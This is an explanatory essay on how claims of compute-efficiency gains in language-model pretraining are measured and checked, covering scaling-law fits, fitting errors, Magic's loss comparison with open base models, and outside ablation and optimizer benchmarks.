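The best-known disagreement over scaling laws came from ordinary choices in small experiments. Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. both described the best model size N for a compute budget C as N ∝ C^a. The allocation exponent a determines how to divide compute between parameters and tokens, and is distinct from α, which determines how fast loss falls. Kaplan et al. found a = 0.88, while Hoffmann et al. found about 0.5. With 100 times more compute, the best model would be 58 times larger by the first estimate and 10 times larger by the second.

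Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the first result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, then changed the setup one step at a time until they got the second. The table gives their exponents for one of the two datasets they used.

| Setup, with changes added in order | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
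| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the decay of the learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer and batch size for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The last layer converts the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest, which distorts the slope of the fitted curve. Warm-up is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long warm-up for every model size, so some small models reached their optimal number of training tokens before it ended.

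These mistakes matter for a multiplier because they affect some scales more than others. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warm-up and better tuning each lowered loss by up to 0.5 at small scale but hardly at all at larger scale. If a developer tunes its smallest models badly, its fitted curve therefore starts too high and falls too steeply. Extended to a large compute budget, the curve predicts too low a loss and makes the new recipe look better than it is. Learning-rate decay, by contrast, lowered loss more as compute grew, though it barely changed the allocation exponent. The gap in loss between two recipes with different schedules can therefore widen with compute for reasons unrelated to their architecture or data.

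Tuning a model well takes more runs than most researchers attempt. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations they saw no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was visible but extrapolated poorly to larger models, and it became accurate only with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to the choice of settings. The share of combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

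They also tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable scaling law from each. This does not contradict Porian and colleagues, who measured the best division of compute between model size and training data, because a counting rule can produce a usable loss curve and still lead to a poor choice of model size. For a published multiplier, the important thing is that parameters are counted the same way in both recipes.

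### Errors in the fit itself

A fitted curve can be wrong even when the training runs behind it are sound. Hoffmann and colleagues published the coefficients of their formula in 2022, and many researchers used them. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a figure in the original paper by reading the position and color of each dot, then fitted the formula again. They got a loss floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, and an exponent for data of 0.37 instead of 0.28.

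Hoffmann and colleagues reported an implausibly narrow confidence interval for the allocation exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, when the original team had probably done fewer than 500. Besiroglu's team obtained an interval about 50 times wider. One of the original paper's lead authors traced the problem to the fitting program, which averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. This made the values so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. Rounding the published coefficients also worsened the fit to the data.

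*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with 115 points taken from a figure and again found an interval more than forty times wider than the published one. It also showed that a common shortcut, starting every repeat of the fit from the same already fitted values, produces a similarly narrow interval, so a team can greatly overstate its certainty without noticing.

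The correction left the main advice intact, since parameters and tokens still grow in nearly equal proportion under the new fit. But it greatly changes calculations of compute savings. By the published formula, the over-trained 8-billion-parameter model described earlier used twice the compute needed to reach its loss. With the coefficients that Besiroglu and colleagues found, it used about 5.5 times the compute needed, though both figures are only indicative.

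A simpler fitting method is also biased. At each compute budget, it fits a parabola to loss against model size and takes the lowest point as the best size. The true curve is usually lopsided, so the parabola's lowest point is in the wrong place even when the data contain no noise. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Meta's published data for Llama 3 and estimated that the resulting choice of model size wasted 6.5% of a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more compute than Maverick's entire pretraining used, but avoiding the waste would improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.07. In simulations based on two multimodal models, whose curves are more lopsided, the method wasted 8% and 10% of the compute, so this bias alone cannot make a small efficiency gain look tenfold.

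### What published studies leave out

Readers can catch such errors only if they can see the data, which most published work does not provide. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Of these, 40 described the model training, 28 described the curve fitting, 19 came with analysis code and 17 provided the measured scores or the models. Most of the papers that reported how many data points they used had fewer than 50, and only 13 papers included a model of more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no agreement on how far a curve can be extended before it becomes unreliable.

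The survey documents omissions but does not show that researchers chose flattering fits. However, a developer makes many of its choices after seeing the losses: which runs to exclude as outliers, whether the fitted curves share a floor, which held-out text to use, and at what loss to quote the ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five outliers, said so, and tested whether including them changed the result. A launch post that gives only a ratio does not disclose these choices, so a reader cannot tell whether the result is typical or the best of twenty.

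### From loss to capability

The evidence so far concerns loss, but Meta claims that the new recipe reaches "the same capabilities". Even in a careful comparison, the multiplier can depend on what is measured. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 7 billion parameters that was nearly identical to the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 except for its architecture. It matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a multiplier of about 1.5, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer, a multiplier of about 2. At the end of pretraining it scored lower than Olmo 3 on code, so a multiplier based on code would be below 1.

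Loss is a good stand-in for capability when the models being compared were trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that such models have similar capabilities at equal loss, even when their size, architecture or tokenizer differs. Their two transformer designs fitted this pattern on several simple tests. The link breaks when the training data differs, because a model can lower its loss on one kind of text by learning things that do not help with a given task.

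In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. The choice of held-out text for measuring loss could also reverse a comparison between training corpora. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, one corpus looked better when the researchers measured loss on web text, and its rival looked better when they measured loss on code.

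Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. A model might raise the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.40 and still start getting the question wrong, if the probability of one wrong answer rises from 0.25 to 0.45. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* traces much of the unpredictability to this dependence on wrong answers, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

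Forecasters can avoid part of the difficulty by predicting in two steps. The Delphi team first predicts a smooth quantity from compute, such as the probability of the right answer, and then converts it to a benchmark score with a curve fitted to older models from other developers. The first step is necessary because, according to marin-community, accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOP even while the probabilities improve. The second step assumes that the curve also holds for the new model.

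How strongly Meta's "specific level of performance" indicates capability therefore depends on whether it was a loss or a benchmark score. Loss can be measured well on small models, but Meta had changed its data, so models with equal loss could still differ in capability. Held-out text that resembled the new training data would also favor the new recipe. A benchmark score would be closer to what Meta claims, but the small models may have been too weak to score above chance, and Meta would have needed a conversion that it does not describe. The claim about capabilities needs evidence from several kinds of task, and Meta published none for this comparison.

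### What developers stake on their fits

Developers have a strong incentive to make accurate forecasts from these curves, because they use them to choose the recipe and size of very expensive runs, and a bad forecast would waste money. Some forecasts have been very good. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts that OpenAI used models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on an internal collection of code.

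This is a good reason to believe that large developers can predict the loss of their own next model. It is a weaker reason to believe a multiplier, because the multiplier also depends on an estimate for the baseline, the old recipe. Developers won't pay for a large run with the old recipe, so no such run will expose an error in its curve. They also don't need an exact ratio to choose between recipes, since they would switch to the new one whether it was 4 or 15 times as efficient.

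Financial stakes have not prevented errors either. Kaplan and colleagues' published scaling law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which turned out to have too many parameters for the data they trained on. A developer's internal decision can also be better than its published number. Hoffmann and colleagues published a formula that implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but they trained the model on 20, in line with two other methods they had used. That choice was sound, and the faulty coefficients stayed in the paper because the run did not depend on them.

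Meta probably did find a large improvement, since a tenfold gain is hard to explain by noise or a poor choice of model size. But Meta's incentive to forecast well is little evidence of whether the gain is fivefold or twentyfold, or whether it applies equally to images, code and general knowledge.

### What a published fit has to state

A reader can judge a multiplier if the developer states:

- the measure of performance, the held-out data or benchmark behind it, and the level at which the developer calculated the ratio;
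- the compute of the largest run on each ladder, and the compute at which the developer quotes the ratio;
- the number of runs, their sizes and token budgets, and any runs left out of the fit;
- the form of the curve and its coefficients for both recipes, including whether they share a floor;
- how the developer counted compute and how much tuning each recipe received;
- whether the baseline is a ladder of its own or a single finished model;
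- a range for the ratio that includes other curves with nearly as good a fit.

The first two items matter most, and a launch post could state both in one sentence. A developer that has since trained the full-size model can also report the loss it predicted beforehand and the actual loss.

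## Loss measured on models whose weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can measure its loss without relying on the developer's curves. To calculate a compute multiplier, outsiders also need the model's training compute, and for that they still depend on the developer to say how many tokens the model processed. With both numbers, they can place the model on a graph of loss against compute and compare it with any recipe that has its own scaling curve.

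### How the measurement works

The tester runs the model on text it did not see in training and records the probability the model gives to each actual next token. These probabilities are enough to calculate bits per byte. Since a byte holds 8 bits, a model that scores 0.2 bits per byte could compress the text to a fortieth of its size. The test needs little compute. Running ten million tokens through DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 49 billion active parameters, takes about 10^18 FLOP, a ten-millionth of what its pretraining took.

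Testers can rarely measure loss on closed models, because doing so requires the probability of each token in a document they submit. Companies usually sell access through an interface that returns only the text a model writes and, sometimes, the probabilities of a few likely tokens.

Public weights are little help if the developer releases only the post-trained model. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning push a model toward answers that earn a reward, so it gives less probability to ordinary documents. Its loss on a research paper usually rises, even if no knowledge has been lost. A fair comparison of pretraining therefore requires base models. DeepSeek offers the V4 Flash base model as a separate download, but many developers do not release theirs.

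### Magic's comparison with four open models

The most detailed case is Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Magic, a company that wants to build coding agents and automate AI research, compared its own recipe with four open base models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. It measured loss on three kinds of text:

- code from its own codebase and from private codebases that it acquired from other startups;
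- recent research papers with few citations;
- step-by-step solutions to private math problems, which Kimi K3 wrote and Magic filtered for correct answers.

Magic trained four models with its current recipe, using between about 10^21 and 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP of compute, and fitted a curve to their losses on each test. Each open model is represented by only one point, with its compute calculated using the 6ND rule.

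The compute figures check out. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on both DeepSeek models, gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for V4 Pro. Magic calculated a more exact parameter count of 48.85 billion, excluding token embeddings, from the dimensions of every block of weights in the published files. The 6ND rule gives 6 × 48.85 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP. Magic's run of 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP reached the same loss on private code, to three decimal places.

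The table shows the losses in bits per byte. The last four rows split the research papers by subject.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Magic, 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP | Magic, 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP | Multiplier over V4 Pro | Range over the four open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 48 | 29–48 |
| Research papers | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 45 | 24–45 |
| Math reasoning | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 127 | 15–127 |
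| Computer science papers | 0.437 | 0.425 | 0.400 | 120 | 62–120 |
| Engineering papers | 0.403 | 0.405 | 0.383 | 48 | 26–49 |
| Physics papers | 0.422 | 0.431 | 0.406 | 29 | 16–29 |
| Math papers | 0.354 | 0.367 | 0.342 | 21 | 12–22 |

The smallest of these ratios is 12, so "more than 10x" is a fair lower bound for the tests in the table. The comparison also avoids the main weakness of Meta's claim, because it does not extrapolate beyond the models Magic trained. In every test, the open models' losses lie between those of Magic's own runs.

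Magic also writes that a model as capable as its largest would cost over $100 million to train with DeepSeek V4 Pro's recipe, against about $4 million with its own. The $100 million figure is an extrapolation, because nobody has trained a model with DeepSeek's recipe to a loss of 0.194 on this code. Magic has no ladder of small models for that recipe, so the estimate is much less certain than the statement that its smaller run matched V4 Pro.

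### How much a small error in loss matters

On private code, Magic's loss falls from 0.222 to 0.202 to 0.194 bits per byte over its three largest runs. The first step took 14 times more compute and the second 10 times more. An error of 0.001 bits per byte therefore changes the multiplier by about 14% between the first two runs and about 34% between the last two, where the curve is flatter.

Rounding alone can noticeably change the multiplier. Dividing V4 Pro's compute by that of the run with equal code loss gives 61, while Magic's curve gives 48. The gap corresponds to about 0.001 bits per byte, which is the largest error that rounding two losses to three decimal places can introduce. Loss on research papers falls faster with compute than loss on code, so the same error changes the multiplier by only 5% to 10%.

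Errors in running the open models matter for the same reason. These models use low-precision arithmetic and unusual attention layers, and a software fault can raise the measured loss slightly. A fault that raised V4 Pro's code loss by 1% would inflate the multiplier by roughly 30% to 80%. Magic ran the open models in two inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, on two generations of Nvidia chips, and found problems with some of the software components. It then had Fireworks, which hosts open models, check the probabilities in Fireworks's own engine. This is the only outside confirmation Magic reports, and it covers the open models but not Magic's.

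Software faults are unlikely to explain most of the gap. V4 Pro's true loss would have to be about 0.196, 3% below the measured 0.202, for the code multiplier to fall from 48 to 10. A fault that large would probably not go unnoticed in all three engines. But a 3% difference in loss could easily come from training data that happens to suit the test, so the choice of data deserves more attention than the arithmetic.

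### Leaked text and well-matched data

A model can do well on a test because its training data contained the test, a problem called contamination. To guard against this, Magic removed open-source code that programmers had copied into the private codebases. It also dropped any test document that shared a run of 96 characters with its training data, or that had too much text in common with a training document overall. It converted the test papers to text with different software than it uses for training data, because a model can learn the quirks of a particular converter.

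Magic cannot search the other developers' training data for the research papers. If some of the papers were in it, the open models would look better than they should and Magic's advantage would be understated, so this possibility is no reason to doubt the claim.

Developers can legitimately choose training data that resembles the test, and no filter removes the effect of that choice. Suppose two recipes produce models that learn equally well from each token, but one developer's training data is a quarter code and the other's is all code. If code loss depended only on how much code a model was trained on, the second developer could match the first's code loss with a quarter of the compute. The multiplier on code would be 4, although neither model learned more from each token.

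Magic says it chose its data for software engineering and AI research. Part of the private code it tested on is its own, so its recipe is aimed at the kind of text on which it measured the gain. As expected, the multiplier over V4 Pro is higher on computer science papers (120) than on math papers (21). The architecture and optimizer were the same for both subjects, so much of this roughly sixfold difference is probably due to data.

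The math reasoning test shows the same effect among the open models. Magic's multipliers over V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra are almost equal on private code, at 48 and 47, but they are 127 and 15 on math solutions written by Kimi K3. Nvidia may have trained Nemotron on more machine-written reasoning, which would make Kimi K3's style easier to predict without making Nemotron better at mathematics.

Magic also measured loss in 167 narrow domains to find gaps in its data, comparing its recipe with the best open model in each. The domains include some that Magic gives low priority, such as facts about notable people, local news and sports. In the group covering local news, world knowledge and law, some multipliers are below 1, which means the open model's recipe needs less compute. A general claim that Magic's recipe is ten times as efficient would be false for those domains.

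Many of these domains cover well-known material that Magic wants in its training data, so it could not remove matching documents. Instead, it had another company's model summarize or reword the sources to avoid rewarding exact recall. But in one medical category, Magic found that Nemotron had memorized specific numbers and phrases from the sources and still predicted them very well after the rewording.

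A comparison of loss on code can miss most of the difference between two models. V4 Flash's loss on private code is only 2% higher than V4 Pro's, but in the *DeepSeek-V4* report, the Flash base model scores 30.1 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, and the Pro base model scores 55.2. On FACTS Parametric, another test of factual recall, the scores are 33.9 and 62.6. Magic's statement that it matches V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute is accurate for private code and roughly accurate for research papers, but the results on world knowledge suggest that its model may not know as many facts.

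Even without a leak, a developer that makes many decisions using the same held-out text gradually fits its recipe to that text, which can also bias a comparison. Magic guards against this in the narrow domains by writing new tests for each model generation, and it created the current knowledge tests after the training run had started. It describes no such precaution for the code, paper and reasoning tests behind its headline figures.

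### Over-training in the baselines

DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on about 675 tokens per active parameter. The usual rule is 20 tokens per parameter. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* that, by this rule, a dataset of 30 trillion tokens calls for a model of about 1.5 trillion parameters. DeepSeek used slightly more data than that, and V4 Pro has about a thirtieth as many active parameters.

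Such ratios are now normal, even in open research projects. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the Marin project finished pretraining in November on a model with 23 billion active parameters, using 18 trillion tokens, or about 780 per active parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much the baselines' over-training inflates Magic's multipliers. In the table, the lower estimate of excess compute uses their published coefficients, and the higher one uses Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected coefficients. A value of 2 means the developer used twice the compute needed to reach that loss.

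| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | 6ND compute (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter | Excess compute from over-training | Magic's multiplier on private code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.3 billion | 32 trillion | 2.55 × 10^24 | 2,400 | 2.1–6.7 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.9 billion | 33 trillion | 9.67 × 10^24 | 675 | 1.3–3.1 | 48 |
| Kimi K2 | 31.7 billion | 15.5 trillion | 2.95 × 10^24 | 490 | 1.2–2.5 | 31 |
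| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55.0 billion | 20 trillion | 6.60 × 10^24 | 365 | 1.1–2.2 | 47 |

These estimates are rough because the formula describes dense models. A mixture-of-experts model can probably make good use of more tokens per active parameter, which would reduce the excess. If the formula does apply to V4 Pro, over-training accounts for a factor of 1.3 to 3.1 of the model's 48, leaving a gain of 16 to 38.

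Comparing the two DeepSeek models suggests that over-training is not the main source of the multipliers. The models have similar recipes, and Flash is far more over-trained, yet its multiplier is smaller than V4 Pro's in all seven of Magic's tests, usually by a little under half. Flash's multiplier is probably smaller because Magic's curve is steeper than DeepSeek's, so Magic's advantage grows with scale. V4 Pro used 3.8 times as much compute as Flash, while Magic's recipe would need only about 2.3 times as much for the same improvement on code.

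The multiplier does not count the compute that DeepSeek saves at inference by over-training. Magic's models may take a lot of compute to run, but Magic does not give their size. If its largest run had followed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 117 billion active parameters and 2.3 trillion training tokens. Generating each token would then take more than twice as much compute as with V4 Pro. A company choosing between the two recipes would have to weigh Magic's much lower training compute against its higher compute per answer.

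### The part that is a better recipe

Magic describes the gain as the product of tens of changes to architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, but does not report how much each source contributed. Magic can fairly count better data as a gain, since data is part of a recipe, but a competitor wants to know how much would carry over to a model trained for other purposes. To test a change, Magic trains three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute and keeps the change if the fitted curve suggests it will help at larger scale. Publishing those comparisons would show how much of the gain came from each source.

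The timing suggests that data contributed a lot. Magic's chart of its own progress gives gains of 1.9x, 11x and 24x from one model generation to the next, and the last step took only from July to September 2026. A 24-fold gain would take more than nine improvements the size of the Muon optimizer's. Better data for the tested domains could produce such a jump much faster, as could the repair of a serious fault in the earlier recipe. (Magic says that it spent a long time hunting bugs.)

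The same chart shows how much a summary figure depends on the choice of tests. It puts Nemotron 3 Ultra at 24 times the efficiency of Magic's 2024 recipe, V4 Pro at 5.6 times and the current recipe at 505 times. Nemotron is thus 21-fold behind the current recipe and V4 Pro 90-fold behind, though the two models are almost level on private code. According to a footnote, Nemotron outperforms V4 Pro "across the board". V4 Pro has the lower loss in five of the seven tests above, so the footnote and the chart probably reflect the wider set of domains.

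### Who could repeat the test

Anyone can download the four open base models in Magic's study and measure their loss on private text of their own, but Magic has released neither its own model nor its test texts, so outsiders cannot repeat the full comparison. Magic also does not report how much text each test contained or give error bars for the ratios. Apart from a short reinforcement-learning run, all its evidence is loss on text, so the study does not cover images, audio or video.

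Magic also has a commercial interest in the result. It presents algorithmic efficiency as its way of competing with companies that own far more chips, and the page ends with an invitation to apply for a job. The measurements are still detailed enough to take seriously, and the loss table is much better evidence than a ratio alone. But nobody outside the company can confirm its models' losses or the compute used to train them. Magic could address both gaps without a public release by letting an independent tester run one model on fresh private text and inspect its training records.

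Other developers publish similar comparisons. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* compares base models by bits per byte on held-out code, question answering, science and math. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on a later model, that model's base version does 5% to 10% better than V4 Pro's on held-out evaluations. The newer model has 16 billion active parameters and trained on 45 trillion tokens, an eighth of them from multimodal data. If every training token passed through all 16 billion parameters, the 6ND rule gives 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 45% of V4 Pro's compute.

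The newer recipe would then have a multiplier of more than 2.2 over the older one on those evaluations. Here over-training makes the gain look smaller, because the newer model is more over-trained, at about 2,800 tokens per active parameter. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes the improvement partly to better training data, so this figure combines the effects of data and architecture, as Magic's does.

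### Could the test settle Meta's claim?

Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, and anyone who accepts the license can download the weights and calculate bits per byte. The result isn't a direct check on pretraining, because the model had already been through ordinary post-training and then, as PyTorch reports, additional safety training to make it harder to misuse. PyTorch also says the model shares a base model with Muse Spark 1.3, but neither its announcement nor Meta's includes a download link for that base model.

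A tester could still measure the released model, but its loss would probably be higher than the base model's by an unknown amount. At the sensitivity of Magic's code test, even a 1% increase in loss would cut the apparent multiplier by about a quarter to almost a half. A poor result would therefore mean little, but a post-trained model that beat other developers' base models on ordinary text would almost certainly have been built on a strong base model.

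Meta also doesn't report the compute, and readers can't estimate it with the 6ND rule because Meta gives the number of active parameters but no token count. The weights are for version 1.2, from August, whereas Meta claimed the tenfold gain in April, for a recipe it may have changed since.

In 2025, Meta published a base version of Llama 4 Maverick, the older model in the comparison, along with its approximate token count. If Meta also released a base checkpoint and a token count for Muse Spark, outsiders would have a loss and a compute figure for each model. They would still need a scaling curve to convert the difference in loss into a ratio of compute, because the two models would not have equal losses. Meta's own curve for the new recipe would be best. Without it, a tester could use a public scaling ladder such as Marin's Delphi series, but would have to assume that Meta's recipe scales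 similarly.

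## Outside experiments that retrain models with equal compute

Outside researchers can train models themselves instead of relying on a company's curves and compute figures. Their strongest option is a compute-matched experiment, in which they train an old and a new variant from scratch on the same data and with the same total compute, changing one thing at a time. If the new variant reliably ends with a lower loss, the change must be responsible. Magic's comparison with finished models could not separate the effects of data and architecture because the recipes differed in many respects.

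Equal token counts do not always mean equal compute, because some architectures use more FLOP per token. As in developers' own experiments, each variant must be tuned separately and trained at several sizes. The runs must also finish before the variants are compared, because losses fall quickly as the learning rate decays near the end, and the variants' ranking can change.

### A decade of innovations, tested one at a time

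Gundlach and colleagues used this design to look for innovations that could account for a well-known estimate of efficiency gains. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024, from a statistical analysis of published language models, that training methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If so, researchers should be able to identify the innovations responsible and measure their effects.

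The team ran ablations on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older one. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and calculated how much more compute it needed than the original to reach a loss of 5.3, a level every version could reach.

| Modern component | Older component | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 |
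| AdamW optimizer | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 or 1.87 (the paper gives both) |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simplified normalization | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine decay of the learning rate | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

Combining the changes produced a smaller gain than these figures imply. When the team reverted four components together to approximate the original 2017 transformer, multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of 3.55. They measured a factor of 1.33 from fitted training curves and 2.7 from individual ones, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. They attribute it to how well a model's components suit one another, since an old component in an otherwise modern model can do more harm than it did in the model it was designed for.

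This complicates dividing up a developer's multiplier. Outside researchers put the gain from Attention Residuals at 1.35, as described earlier, and Moonshot claims 2.5 for the whole Kimi K3 recipe. Dividing 2.5 by 1.35 suggests a gain of 1.85 from K3's remaining changes, but only if the gains multiply.

The total gain from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the modern transformer was a factor of 7.9 at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, data or tokenizers, so they took factors of 2, 3 and 1.6, respectively, from other research. That brings the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained. They also noticed that papers proposing an innovation reported much larger gains from it than later papers that used it as a baseline.

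### How a gain can grow with scale

Most of the missing factor could come from innovations that do little for small models and a lot for large ones. Suppose an old recipe has a scaling exponent of 0.08, a new one has 0.10, and the new recipe's multiplier is 1.1 at 10^18 FLOP. The table gives each recipe's loss above the floor, scaled so that the old recipe's value is 1.00 at that budget.

| Compute (FLOP) | Old recipe | New recipe | Multiplier |
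|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 0.7 |
| 10^18 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| 10^21 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 4.4 |
| 10^24 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 17 |

A researcher with 10^17 FLOP would reject the new recipe. With 10^18 FLOP and a loss floor of 1.9, the new recipe's total loss would be 0.3% lower than the old recipe's, only about three times the normal variation between identical runs. A company with 10^24 FLOP would save 94% of its compute by using the new recipe.

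Gundlach and colleagues looked for this pattern by training each design at many sizes. The transformer's exponent was clearly larger than the LSTM's, but the innovations since 2017 hardly changed it, from 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer to 0.093 for the modern one. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a large budget for 2023, they estimate that moving from LSTMs to transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352. Dividing compute between parameters and tokens as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, instead of as Kaplan and colleagues did, contributes another factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes contribute 2.6. The product is about 3,360, although the paper's abstract gives 6,930. Dividing 22,000 by the lower figure leaves a factor of 6.5 for better data, tokenizers, small innovations and error.

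The estimate for 2023 could be far off because it extrapolates more than 60,000-fold in compute beyond the largest training run. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters, so that run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the predicted loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The factor of 3.7 was calculated, not measured in an experiment, and the calculation uses Hoffmann and colleagues' original coefficients, which came from a faulty fit. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap with transformers.

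The evidence is stronger for the general pattern than for the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the same analysis estimates only about a 20-fold gain over a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give in that time. Most of the larger figure therefore applies only to developers with large budgets, and only when the comparison starts from LSTMs. It is of little use for checking Meta's and Moonshot's claims about how much a 2026 recipe improves on a 2025 transformer.

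Scale dependence also limits what outside experiments can refute. If a developer reports a tenfold gain at 10^24 FLOP and an independent team finds a twofold gain at 10^19, both could be right. The independent team can make its result more informative by fitting a scaling exponent for each method and checking whether the curves diverge as compute increases.

### Optimizers and the untuned baseline

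Outsiders have tested optimizers more thoroughly than any other part of the recipe, since they can be swapped without changing the model or the data. AdamW, which has been the standard choice for years, scales the update to each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and Soap treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjust the update as a whole. Papers introducing new optimizers typically reported that the new optimizer needed at most half as many tokens as AdamW.

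In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, with 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. For each optimizer they changed one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this in full for six combinations of model size and data, retuned only the sensitive settings for six more, and used the results to predict good settings for the largest models. They measured speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimizer used.

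| Optimizer | Published speed-up | After equal tuning, up to 520 million parameters | At 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | Not significant | Not tested |
| MARS | 2 | Under 1.2 on average for this type | Not tested |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | Under 1.2 on average for this type | Not tested |
| Muon | 2 | About 1.3, at most 1.4 | About 1.1 |
| Soap | 1.4 | About 1.3, at most 1.4 | About 1.1 |

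Most of the published advantage came from weak baselines. Several earlier papers, including those on MARS and Cautious AdamW, compared their methods with AdamW using GPT-3's settings. When Wen and colleagues tuned only the learning rate in that setup, AdamW became twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. The Soap paper was one of the few to tune its baseline separately, and its claim held up best. The Sophia paper also tuned the baseline's learning rate, but its software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW unusually low.

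Muon's advantage over AdamW also shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon still had lower loss but no longer had better benchmark scores, averaging 66.98 against 67.15 for AdamW. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter.

A team at New York University soon disputed the decline. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* reports that Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, kept a speed-up of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The team used a theoretical rule to adjust the learning rate to each layer's size. They also made weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, inversely proportional to the model's width. Without these adjustments, the speed-up quickly disappeared as the models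 grew.

The two results differ only slightly when compared by loss. If loss follows a power law with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, speed-ups of 1.1 and 1.4 correspond to losses 1.2% apart, a difference that slightly wrong settings could produce. Wen's team checked its predicted settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models with a full search, but the check it describes was for AdamW, so Muon's settings may have been further from ideal.

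Later work by Kaiyue Wen, who led the skeptical benchmark, supports that explanation. Weight decay affects how far each update turns a weight matrix because it limits the matrix's size, and the same update turns a large matrix less than a small one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) replaces this indirect control with Hyperball, which fixes the size of each weight matrix and of each update. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball had a speed-up of 1.2 to 1.3, against about 1.1 for ordinary Muon, and the advantage grew with longer training. In an 8-billion-parameter test, it finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so this test was less carefully controlled than the smaller ones.

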